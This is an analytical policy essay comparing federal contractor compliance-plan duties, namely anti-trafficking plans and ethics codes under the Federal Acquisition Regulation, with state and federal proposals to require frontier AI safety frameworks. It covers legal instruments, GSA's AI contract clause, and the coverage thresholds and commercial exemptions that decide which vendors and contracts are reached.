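# Federal contractor compliance plans as a precedent for required AI safety frameworks

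## What federal compliance-plan duties are

The United States government buys goods and services from private firms on terms that come largely from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Many of those terms concern price, delivery and payment, but a few require the contractor to keep a written program against a particular kind of misconduct. Some require a compliance plan, a document setting out how the firm will prevent, detect and correct the misconduct. Others require an internal control system, meaning the staff, procedures, reviews and reporting channels used to detect and correct it. Contractors have had such duties on human trafficking and fraud for years. These duties are a precedent for a newer idea, that companies selling the most capable AI models to the government should have to keep a written safety framework as a condition of the sale.

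### How a clause comes to bind a contractor

Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) rules mostly apply to a contractor through the contract it signs. The policy parts of the FAR give instructions to government buyers, and Part 52 contains ready-made clauses for those buyers to put into contracts. Each clause has a prescription, a short rule on when to use it. For the anti-trafficking clause, number 52.222-50, the FAR's *Solicitation provision and contract clause* requires its use "in all solicitations and contracts" (a solicitation is the government's invitation to make offers). Once the firm has signed, the government can enforce the clause like other contract terms, for example by suspending payments or ending the contract.

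*The Government Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how a contract clause turns ethics advice into an obligation. Part 3 of the FAR advises every contractor that it "should have a written code of business ethics and conduct". A firm can ignore this advice without breaching its contract, unless the contract contains clause 52.203-13. In that case, "should" becomes "shall", and the firm must have its code within 30 days of award. An AI framework policy in the FAR would likewise be only advice unless a contract clause made it binding.

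The trafficking clause is in every contract and prohibits all contractors from trafficking, but its compliance-plan requirement applies only to larger pieces of work abroad. The ethics clause exempts small businesses and sellers of commercial products and services from the control system, but not from the written code. The prime contractor, the firm that deals directly with the government, must also write the substance of the trafficking clause into all its subcontracts, and that of the ethics clause into the larger and longer ones. A company can therefore have these duties without having signed a contract with a federal agency.

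The wording is changing because the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, has been redrafting all of it since 2025. According to the National Law Review, the council first posted model text, which agencies had 30 days to adopt through class deviations (authorized departures from the FAR for a whole class of contracts). Formal rulemaking followed. In *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), the law firm Wiley counted eight of 12 planned rulemakings under way by September 2026. The proposed Part 3 keeps the requirement for contractor ethics codes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process*. In the meantime, a contract signed in 2026 may carry wording that differs from the codified clause.

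Three officials have a role in enforcement. The contracting officer signs the contract, administers it and can end it. The agency's inspector general, an independent auditor, investigates suspected wrongdoing. The suspending and debarring official can bar a firm from new federal awards, temporarily or for a fixed term. Under FAR section 22.1704, which the J. J. Keller Compliance Network reproduces, a contracting officer who receives credible information about a trafficking violation must promptly notify the other two officials and, where appropriate, law enforcement. The contracting officer may also direct the contractor to take specific steps to stop the violation or to enforce its own compliance plan. A defective plan counts as a violation because it breaches the clause, but this process starts only after someone notices the defect.

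### The anti-trafficking plan and the ethics program

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's clause 52.222-50, *Combating Trafficking in Persons* (2025), bans forced labor and sex trafficking on government contracts. It also bans practices that recruiters and employers use to trap migrant workers, such as confiscating passports, charging recruitment fees, lying about wages or living conditions, and refusing to pay the fare home. A 2015 rule in the Federal Register added the compliance plan requirement. Throughout the contract, a contractor with enough work abroad must maintain a plan suited to the size of the job and its trafficking risk.

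The contractor writes and keeps this plan. By the time work starts, it must post the relevant contents at the workplace and on its website, if it has one, so workers and the public can usually see at least part of the plan. The contracting officer can get the full plan on request, but *Human Trafficking* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, points out that officials are not required to request it. The agency should receive, without asking, a signed certification that the firm has implemented a plan. The contractor must submit one before award, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Certification Regarding Trafficking in Persons Compliance Plan* (2025), and another every year afterwards.

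Clause 52.203-13, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021), is about cheating the government through fraud, bribery, conflicts of interest, illegal gratuities and false claims for payment. It requires a written code and, for contractors outside the exemptions, a training program and an internal control system with features such as a hotline and periodic reviews. A company's general ethics policy may not be enough. The National Law Review noted that such policies typically cover harassment, data privacy or insider trading, whereas a code for government work must address accurate invoices, kickbacks and the handling of nonpublic bid information.

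The firm must make a copy of this code available to each employee working on the contract, but the clause does not require it to publish the code, give it to the contracting officer or certify that it exists. The contractor reports to the government mainly when something has gone wrong. If it has credible evidence that one of its people or subcontractors has committed certain federal crimes or violated the False Claims Act (the statute against false claims for federal money), it must tell the inspector general in writing, with a copy to the contracting officer. Auditors and investigators can also ask for documents, and a contractor that has to run a control system must cooperate with them.

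Under both clauses, the required plan or code supports a prohibition that would exist without it. A contractor that uses forced labor has broken its contract even if its plan is exemplary, although the contracting officer may treat the plan as a mitigating factor. Bribery is a crime regardless of what the firm's code contains. The requirements are meant to make conduct already known to be wrong less likely and easier to detect.

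### Frontier safety frameworks and the laws that require them

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The major developers began writing them voluntarily. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, made them a legal duty for large developers. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its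 developer or user. Large developers must write a framework, implement it, comply with it and publish it on their websites. They may redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws that cover safety frameworks.

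- **California.** SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, as the National Law Review set out in *California's SB 53* (2026).
- **New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The framework duty, in New York General Business Law's *Transparency requirements* (2026), copies California's almost word for word, except that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. Registration for developers is already open, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).
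- **Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, as Northern Public Radio reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). It starts in 2027, by the account in Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It goes further than the other two in requiring annual independent audits of developers' safety practices, a feature that Edinger (2026), in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, described when the bill was awaiting signature.

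Congress has passed no equivalent of the state laws, which bind large developers whether or not they sell to the government. A federal agency buying in 2027 should therefore find that its largest AI vendors already have frameworks, but those frameworks may not cover what the agency most needs to know. California's SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer can comply with a framework that omits harms a federal customer might cause with the model.

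The state laws also lack the backstop that the two FAR clauses have. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) observes that no California law sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. But a developer that publishes a lax framework and follows it appears to have done what the law requires of its framework, and AI law has no rule as settled as the ban on forced labor that could be enforced against the developer afterwards.

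Two proposals, neither of which is law, could change that. On November 18, 2026, California released recommendations under which "the state, not companies themselves" would set baseline safety standards, with mandatory independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A bill in the New York State Senate would have a state office adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

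### What the contracting record can show

A technical standard for AI would set a required result, such as a level of dangerous capability above which nobody may release a model. A framework mandate like California's SB 53 requires each developer to define its own thresholds, describe how it tests against them and explain what it does when a model crosses one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, explains that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and the technology moves quickly, so the law lets them design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

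Compliance-plan duties work in much the same way. The agency requires the contractor to have a plan, lists what it must address, and leaves the rest, such as how to design a hotline or vet recruiters, to the contractor's judgment. One difference is that the trafficking clause also contains some fixed rules (no recruitment fees, housing that meets host-country standards), while the California law has few. But both regulate how a firm manages itself, and in both cases officials usually see the firm's description of its conduct rather than the conduct itself. If contractors have responded to such duties with boilerplate, or agencies have filed the plans unread, a framework mandate built the same way could fail in the same way. How contractors and agencies have behaved is therefore evidence of how AI vendors and agencies would behave, though it is better evidence about paperwork and oversight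 than about the technical quality of safety measures.

That evidence can bear on three separate things, and success on one says little about the next.

Whether a written plan exists is the easiest thing to establish, though it is easier for an outsider under some of the three regimes than others. Anyone can look for a California framework on the developer's website. For a trafficking plan, the agency has the contractor's certification and can ask for the document. For an ethics code, the agency has no certification and no right under the clause to routine delivery of the code, so an official may learn that a firm has no code only after an investigation has begun.

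A plan is **complete** if it contains everything the rule requires. To check, someone must compare the full text with a list of minimum elements. GAO did this for six anti-trafficking plans and found that four fell short, so a plan can lack required parts even though the firm may well have certified it. When AI developers publish their safety frameworks, journalists and researchers can make the same comparison without waiting for an auditor, at least for the parts the developer has not redacted.

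The record is thinnest on whether compliance plans change what people do, largely because the effect is hard to measure. Reported violations are a poor measure because a working hotline increases the number of reports, and a contractor that reports nothing may have no violations or may not be looking for them. A fair test would compare similar contracts with and without the duty, perhaps those just above and just below the dollar threshold. GAO's sample of 12 contracts was not designed to show whether the plans are effective.

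The third test is even harder to apply to AI. The catastrophes that frameworks address are rare, so several years without one would prove very little about whether the frameworks had prevented anything. It would be more practical to ask first whether the developer did what its framework committed it to do, and then whether doing so lowered the risk. Since SB 53 makes compliance with the framework a legal duty in itself, a regulator with access to the developer's records could answer the first question within a year or two. Answering the second requires technical evidence about the models, which no record of federal contracting can provide.

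## Choosing the legal instrument

A duty to keep a safety framework could come from an act of Congress, an executive order from the president, a change to the FAR, or a clause that one agency writes for its own contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the rest of the government, wrote such a clause for AI in 2026. Drafters often combine instruments. Congress or the president sets the policy, the FAR Council turns it into a clause, and agencies may use a class deviation to put that clause into contracts before the formal rule is ready. The choice of instrument for each part of the duty matters because whoever created that part can usually remove it.

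| Mandate | Legal basis | Time to take effect | Reach | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written ethics code (2007) | FAR rule adopted as policy | 10 months from proposal | Larger domestic contracts, except for commercial items | FAR Council |
| Duty to report contractor crime (2008) | Statute, then FAR rule | Under six months from the act | Larger contracts, including commercial and overseas ones | Congress |
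| Trafficking compliance plan (2015) | Executive order and statute, then FAR rule | 29 months from the order | Overseas work above $500,000 | Congress |
| Clause 52.222-90 (2026) | Executive order, then deviations | Under three months from the order | Contracts across executive agencies | The president |
| GSA's AI clause (2026) | One agency's class deviation | Seven months from the first public draft | Contracts made through GSA | GSA |

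### The ethics clause: policy first, then a statute

Before 2007 the government had no common policy on contractors' ethics codes. The Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency had their own policies, and the Defense Department's only recommended a code. In February 2007 the two councils that draft FAR rules, one for defense and one for civilian agencies, published a proposed common clause in the Federal Register. A firm with a contract worth more than $5 million and lasting at least 120 days would need a written code within 30 days of award, and a training program and internal control system within 90. The draft gave only examples of what the control system should include, such as periodic reviews, a hotline, and timely reports to the government of suspected violations.

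The councils left purchases of commercial items out of the contractor ethics rule, partly because no statute or executive order required the rule and partly because ethics programs were not standard commercial practice. An AI safety framework rule without such a mandate could exclude many model purchases for the same reasons, since AI companies sell many of the same models to the government and the public.

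Forty-two respondents wrote to the councils. Fifteen only wanted more time, and most of the others supported the rule. Critics argued that a written code does not make anyone behave ethically, and that the rule duplicated laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which governs public companies' accounting and controls. One critic feared that the rule would "fundamentally change the Government's role" in contractors' ethics programs, which had until then been voluntary. The councils replied in the Federal Register (2007) that no law guarantees compliance, but a code provides a standard for measuring conduct. They added that Sarbanes-Oxley applies only to accounting firms and publicly traded companies, and lets a company go without a code if it explains why.

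The councils' evidence that advice had failed came from the Army official in charge of suspensions and debarments. Most of the small businesses he encountered in misconduct cases had no compliance program, even though the Defense Department recommended one. Yet the final rule exempted small businesses from the training program and the control system, so they were required to have only the code.

Several respondents also thought the rule would cost the government too much to administer. The councils answered that officials would check compliance as part of ordinary contract administration and "will not be reviewing plans unless a problem arises". They rejected a suggestion to make the code a condition of award, because that could delay new contracts. Both answers made the rule easier to adopt, and they help explain why an agency today may never see a contractor's code.

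The final rule of November 23, 2007 also left out the duties to disclose suspected violations and to cooperate fully with investigators. The councils moved both to a separate rulemaking, which the Justice Department had requested in May. The Federal Register's *Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program and Disclosure Requirements* (2008) reports that on November 14, 2007, nine days before the final rule came out, the councils proposed to make every example element of the control system mandatory and to add new ones. They also proposed to require contractors to disclose crimes, and to suspend or debar those that knowingly failed to do so. A further proposal in May 2008 extended the clause to commercial items and to work abroad.

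Of the 36 respondents who commented on mandatory disclosure, 17 opposed it. They argued that nobody had shown that voluntary disclosure was failing, and that a drop in reports might mean only that contractors were committing fewer violations. One respondent recalled that Richard Cheney, as defense secretary, had withdrawn an earlier proposal, arguing that codes of conduct are meaningful only if companies adopt them voluntarily. The councils replied that, according to the Justice Department and inspectors general, contractors had largely ignored the voluntary policy for 10 years. They added that the critics did not dispute that few firms used the Defense Department's disclosure program.

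Congress settled the matter on June 30, 2008, with the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act, part of a supplemental spending law. It gave the FAR councils 180 days to require contractors to report federal crimes and overpayments connected with their larger contracts, including contracts for commercial items and work overseas. The councils now considered the objections to compulsory disclosure "primarily moot". They issued the final rule on November 12, and it took effect a month later, within the deadline. They met it because they had already drafted the rule and nearly finished two rounds of comments. A statute that ordered a framework clause with no existing draft would probably take longer to carry out.

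The act covered less than the rule. It required contractors to report crimes, but not violations of the civil False Claims Act, and it did not set out the elements of a control system. One respondent objected that the government should not make those elements mandatory without a statute or executive order. The councils replied that the rule set minimum expectations and did not prescribe specific ethical requirements. Other respondents wanted the disclosure duty and its penalties cut back to what the act required. The councils answered that they had begun the rule as a matter of policy and had to judge each part not required by statute "on its own merits". The FAR Council could therefore withdraw the control system requirement by itself, whereas only Congress can repeal the duty to report crimes. An AI act would make the equivalent mistake if it required developers to report incidents but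 left the framework itself to the regulators' discretion.

### The trafficking plan: an order and a statute together

The trafficking plan had statutory backing almost from the beginning, but it still took longer. The FAR takes its definition of severe trafficking from the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000, and its clause has banned contractors from buying commercial sex since 2006. Findings by agency inspectors general and the Commission on Wartime Contracting then suggested that prohibitions were not enough. On September 25, 2012, President Obama signed Executive Order 13627, which required compliance plans and annual certifications for larger overseas work. Congress enacted similar requirements on January 2, 2013, in Title XVII of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2013.

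The councils held a public meeting in March 2013, proposed a rule that September and received comments from 20 respondents. The final rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Ending Trafficking in Persons*, was published in the Federal Register in January 2015 and took effect on March 2. Its clause applied to new contracts, and contracting officers also had to negotiate it into existing standing contracts if they expected to place more orders under them. That step is worth copying for AI, because agencies can buy software for years under a contract that predates a new clause.

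The drafters had to reconcile differences between the statute and the order. The statute banned "unreasonable" recruitment fees, while the order banned all of them. The order let a contractor explain why its workers' housing fell short of host-country standards, but the statute did not. In each case the councils chose the stricter version, so that contractors would comply with both. They also preferred the total ban on fees because enforcing a ban on unreasonable ones would require evidence about what a reasonable fee was. But the total ban comes from the order, so if a president revoked the order, the FAR Council could fall back to the weaker statutory wording.

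The statute also prevented the councils from fixing problems that respondents pointed out. One predicted that contractors would split subcontracts to stay below $500,000, and another wanted the duty to cover service contracts above $25,000. The councils replied that the statute and the order set the thresholds. When a respondent asked for plans to be available while firms were still competing for a contract, the councils answered that the statute requires a contractor to provide its plan only on request. The weakness that GAO criticized in 2024, that officials don't have to ask for the plan, comes from the act.

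Companies objected to posting their plans because wage and recruiting details could be proprietary. The councils kept the requirement, which is statutory, but allowed a contractor to post a summary of the plan's five components. They also noted that the rule does not require the website to be open to the public. AI developers raise the same concern about trade secrets, and a drafter could likewise require posting but accept a summary. But unless the rule expressly requires publication, a vendor might post its summary where only employees can see it.

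### What an executive order can do alone

Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, barred employment discrimination by federal contractors. Under it, larger contractors had to keep written affirmative action programs. Each firm wrote its own program, as AI developers now write their own safety frameworks, and the practice lasted nearly 60 years. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the corresponding text was then removed from the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Contractors' duties toward veterans and workers with disabilities rest on statutes, so revoking the order did not end them.

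An executive order can add a duty just as abruptly. On March 26, 2026, Executive Order 14398 established that agencies should not do business with contractors that engage in racially discriminatory diversity, equity and inclusion activities. The FAR Council updated its model text to match, and GSA approved changes to the deviations it was already using for four parts of the FAR. Agencies used such deviations to add clause 52.222-90 to contracts that spring, whereas the trafficking plan requirement had taken more than two years of ordinary rulemaking.

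A president could also use an executive order to require AI vendors to keep safety frameworks, and new contracts could include the clause within a few months. An order would suit a simple requirement, such as giving the agency a copy of a framework the vendor already has, better than a demanding one. A vendor that expects the next president to revoke the order has little reason to hire staff and build testing systems that only the order requires.

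### What the FAR overhaul changes

The FAR rewrite that began in 2025 makes a statutory basis more valuable. When HHS, the federal health department, adopted its own deviations, it listed removing language "not required by statute" as one of its aims. Agencies can also replace rules quickly by deviation. GSA approved new versions of Parts 9, 12 and 22 on September 26, 2025, and began using them on November 3. Part 22 includes the policy on trafficking. In December 2025 the Department of Commerce (2025) issued one memorandum covering Parts 1 through 53 and withdrew 14 earlier ones.

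The FAR Council published proposed rules in June and September 2026. The draft of Part 3 keeps the requirement for ethics codes, but the overhaul also includes a proposal under which clauses that no statute requires would lapse after five years unless the council renews them.

A sunset would affect the two precedents differently. Title XVII requires the trafficking plan and its certification, so both should survive. The ethics clause's duty to report crimes also has a statutory basis, but the written code and internal control system began as policy and could be due for renewal every five years. A framework clause adopted without a statute would be in the same position. Some periodic review would be useful for AI, because a list of dangerous capabilities drawn up in 2027 could be badly out of date by 2032. A drafter can provide for this by requiring regular updates to the clause, without letting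 the whole duty expire by default.

Agencies also face limits on adding new clauses. In a July 2026 memo, GSA (2026) explained that agencies must minimize regulations that are not based in a statute or executive order, essential to sound procurement, or in line with the overhaul's model text. An agency that wanted its own clause requiring AI safety frameworks would therefore do best to tie it to an existing statute or executive order.

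### GSA's clause on large language models

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 already places contractual duties on AI vendors, although it deals mainly with government data. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies when the government buys a product, such as a chatbot or an AI agent, in which a large language model is a material feature and processes government data. The law firm Alston & Bird described the June draft as intended for GSA's government-wide contracts. Many agencies buy from these contracts, so a clause written by one agency can apply to purchases by others.

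The first draft, released on March 6, 2026, could have worked against safety frameworks. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have licensed the government to use a vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting vendor policy or term. It would also have barred the system from refusing a request on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although the vendor would not have had to retrain the model. SB 53 requires a developer to have a framework but lets it choose most of the commitments, so if a framework committed the developer to block some category of dangerous request, GSA could have treated that block as discretionary. Vendors would also have had to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with a non-federal regulatory framework, which appears to include state AI laws.

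The draft came out during a dispute over this question. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Defense Department had reportedly told Anthropic to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes", and after the two sides fell out, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) says the draft "sent shockwaves" through the contracting community. Within three weeks, GSA had postponed adding the clause to its standard contracts and extended the comment period to April 3, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported.

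GSA published a revised draft on June 17 and asked for comments before deciding on a "deviation and/or formal rulemaking" (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The revised draft dropped both the license for any lawful purpose and the bar on refusals, according to a comparison of the drafts by Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). This removal matters more for a framework mandate than anything GSA added, because an agency cannot sensibly require a vendor to have a safety policy in one clause and forbid the vendor to act on it in another.

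The June draft also covered cases where the firm selling to the government had not built the model, a problem any framework clause would share. It required the prime contractor to exercise due diligence over the other companies involved, which Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) listed as the model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explained that the contractor could do this by putting the clause's terms into those companies' contracts or by obtaining attestations, signed statements that they would adhere to the terms. A reseller could not write a safety framework for someone else's model, but it could obtain a statement from the developer that one exists.

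Industry still objected. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and asked for a phased start. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that it was unclear when the clause applied and that the terms departed from commercial practice. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), an article in the trade publication FedScoop, lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the draft's critics. Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

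GSA accepted part of this. It issued the final clause as a class deviation on September 28, 2026, effective October 19, and has not set a date for the formal rulemaking that will follow. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the flow-down duties now apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. The clause no longer covers AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. GSA also capped a contractor's liability for system shutdown costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. Contracting officers can choose to add the clause to existing contracts.

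The final clause has two notice duties that a framework mandate could borrow. A contractor must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. It has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, increases bias in its outputs, or makes it less accurate. The government may run its own automated tests of the model, including safety tests, and may suspend use at any time.

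None of this amounts to a safety framework. The March draft required vendors to supply existing documents on request, such as system cards (developers' published descriptions of a model and its testing), but not a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Neither Wiley's summary of the final clause nor Will's mentions one. The lack of a plan weakens the seven-day notice, because a contracting officer who learns that a vendor has relaxed a guardrail needs to know how strict it was before and what steps the vendor had promised to take before relaxing it. A framework would provide that baseline. Without one, the vendor largely decides for itself which changes are material.

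The clause also shows how a procurement rule can pick up political conditions. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the March draft turned these into contract terms, including a ban on favoring "ideological dogmas". Most of that language is gone. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, to the change. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors whose output they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text left less room for this than the drafts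 had, but still some. A framework clause that required "adequate" or "responsible" safety measures without defining those terms would give officials the same kind of discretion.

GSA could add a framework requirement to this clause with another deviation. That is probably the quickest route short of an executive order, and it would reach agencies across the government that buy through GSA. It would not cover AI bought through other agencies' own contracts, and a separate statute limits the new certifications an agency can demand from vendors. GSA could also withdraw the requirement as easily as it added it. The deviation would be most useful as a trial while Congress considers a bill that names the framework, its minimum contents and a deadline for the FAR rule.

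## Deciding which vendors and contracts are covered

The ethics and trafficking duties apply to a contract based on its price, its length, where the work takes place, and whether the public buys the same product or service. None of these factors measures how dangerous an AI model might be, and a rule that copied them would miss most of the ways agencies now get access to frontier models.

### The tests in the two clauses

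The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contract clauses* section requires the ethics clause when the contracting officer expects a contract to exceed $7.5 million and the work lasts 120 days or more. Every firm with the clause needs a written code and must report crimes. But the regulation does not require a training program or an internal control system if the contractor has represented itself as a small business for that award, or if the contract is for a commercial product or service. A large software company with a three-year, $50 million commercial subscription contract therefore needs a code, but no hotline or periodic reviews of its own practices.

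The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires a trafficking compliance plan and certification only if the contract includes more than $700,000 of services performed outside the United States or supplies acquired there. The contract's total value does not matter, so a $50 million contract with only $600,000 of work abroad needs no plan. Commercial sellers get no general exemption. The requirement excludes only commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items, which are commercial products sold in quantity and supplied to the government unmodified.

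The COTS exclusion covers supplies but not services. A company that sells unmodified copies of a program could rely on it, but one that runs the same program for the agency from a foreign data center probably could not. A framework rule with a COTS exclusion could likewise treat the same model differently depending on whether it is downloaded or hosted.

Both clauses also apply to subcontractors, through different flow-down rules:

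- **Ethics clause.** The clause goes into subcontracts above the same dollar threshold that last more than 120 days. The exemptions carry over, so a small or commercial subcontractor needs only the code and the reporting duty.
- **Trafficking clause.** The prohibition reaches every subcontract, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires a plan only where the subcontract itself has more than $700,000 of covered work or supplies abroad.

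Prime contractors complained in 2008 that the requirement to include the ethics clause in subcontracts would make them police their suppliers. The FAR councils replied in the Federal Register that a prime contractor need not review or approve a subcontractor's ethics code or control system. It can check that they exist as part of its ordinary oversight, and it risks debarment only if it fails to disclose violations it knows about. Subcontractors report crimes directly to the inspector general, because the Justice Department thought some would be uncomfortable reporting through the prime contractor. Both arrangements suit AI contracts, because a reseller cannot judge a developer's safety framework and a developer would not want to send details of a serious incident through a reseller.

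### Why commercial sellers get an exemption

The commercial exemption goes back to the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. Congress wanted agencies to buy ordinary commercial products where they could, instead of goods made to government specifications, but terms found only in government contracts deterred commercial sellers. The act therefore steered the FAR toward limiting commercial contracts to clauses that implement a law or executive order applying to commercial purchases, or that match customary commercial practice.

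Congress also limited how its future procurement laws apply to commercial contracts. The U.S. Code's *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercial products and commercial services*, section 1906 of Title 41, requires the FAR to list laws that do not apply to those contracts. A new procurement law goes on the list unless it provides for criminal or civil penalties, it refers to section 1906 and states that it applies anyway, or the FAR Council determines in writing that exempting commercial purchases would not be in the government's best interest. Anyone can petition to add a missing law, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the section, and the government's procurement policy chief must then add it unless the council decides against the exemption within 60 days. The U.S. Code's *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercially available off-the-shelf items* sets up a separate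 list for those items. Defense contracts follow both lists, and the U.S. Code also calls for a list of the defense-only clauses that may apply to commercial purchases.

The Drug-Free Workplace Act closely resembles a framework mandate because it requires contractors to publish a policy and run an awareness program for employees. However, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Inapplicable Laws* includes it in a list of laws that don't apply to commercial contracts, with an exception for contracts with individuals. An AI statute that required only that "contractors shall maintain a safety framework" could end up on the same list, and the duty would then cover almost none of the models the government buys. The drafter can prevent this with one sentence that names section 1906 and applies the duty to commercial products and services despite it.

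The 2008 ethics rule shows how the exemption works when a statute covers only part of a rule. Several respondents said that extending the rule to commercial items was inconsistent with the 1994 act. One predicted that government-only clauses would drive commercial suppliers away, and another that companies would need separate standards of conduct for government business and everything else. An inspector general replied in effect that a duty to report crimes should not depend on the type of contract. The councils followed the new statute instead of settling the argument on its merits. Because the statute covered commercial items, they extended the disclosure duty and the code to commercial sellers. Because it did not mention the internal control system, they left commercial sellers exempt from that requirement.

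One respondent questioned applying the trafficking clause to commercial items, but the councils kept those items covered because they believed the rule matched the trafficking statutes. They also agreed to add the clause to the standard list of terms for commercial subcontracts (Federal Register, 2009).

Large AI developers already publish safety frameworks, so the FAR Council could reasonably find that keeping one is customary commercial practice for them and apply a clause to them even without a federal statute. The councils lacked this argument in 2007, when ethics programs were not standard commercial practice. The argument is weaker for duties that no commercial customer asks for, such as giving an agency the unredacted framework.

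The current rewrite of the FAR makes the exemption more important, because an exemption for commercial sellers leaves out more purchases when agencies classify more of them as commercial. When the FAR Council released its new model text for commercial buying in August 2025, the White House procurement office said agencies could begin dropping a third of the requirements from future contracts, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12*. No statute or executive order imposed these requirements, and they had little to do with results. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* put the revised rules for commercial buying into use on February 1, 2026. One of the rules proposed in June 2026 would require agencies to buy commercial products and services to the "maximum extent practicable", as FedScoop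 reported.

### The small-business exemption

In 2008 the councils estimated that the ethics clause would apply to 2,700 prime contractors a year, 1,050 of them small businesses. Small businesses were exempt from running a control system, so nearly four in ten covered firms had no duty to run one, even before counting those covered by the commercial exemption. The councils wanted to limit the cost to small firms, and one inspector general's office called the small-business exemption reasonable. Universities asked for the same treatment, but the councils refused, saying that Congress had "made clear its preference for fewer, rather than more exemptions" and that the training program only had to suit the size of the organization.

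The exemption makes less sense for frontier AI. Federal size standards classify a firm as small by its revenue or number of employees. A new AI lab can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model with a small staff and little revenue, so it could qualify as a small business under a revenue-based standard. Compliance costs are a real concern for a ten-person firm that builds an application on someone else's model, but a framework rule can spare such a firm by applying only to the model's developer.

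### How the government buys frontier AI

Most federal users get the same models as private customers, usually with added security or in a separate government environment. These offerings are probably commercial services under the FAR, whose definition covers services of a type sold competitively in substantial quantities at market prices. Minor changes for the government do not stop a product from being commercial. A safety framework requirement that copied the ethics clause's commercial exemption would therefore leave out most frontier vendors, including the largest.

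Agencies can reach these models by several routes, and some of them bypass the contract tests altogether.

A dollar threshold is meant to reserve the paperwork for important contracts, but a promotional price can put an AI service used across the government below any threshold. In August 2025, GSA announced that federal agencies could buy OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, and Google priced its Gemini package at 47 cents per agency. If 400 federal bodies had taken the $1 offer, the total would have been $400. At an illustrative commercial price of $20 per user per month, 100,000 federal users would cost $24 million a year.

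GSA's standing schedule contracts, under which many agencies place orders, are a partial exception. The councils explained in 2008 that the threshold applies to the anticipated value of all orders under such a contract, not to each order. If a vendor adds a $1 license to a schedule contract that already has large sales, the contract may already include the ethics clause, though the commercial exemption still removes the requirement for a control system.

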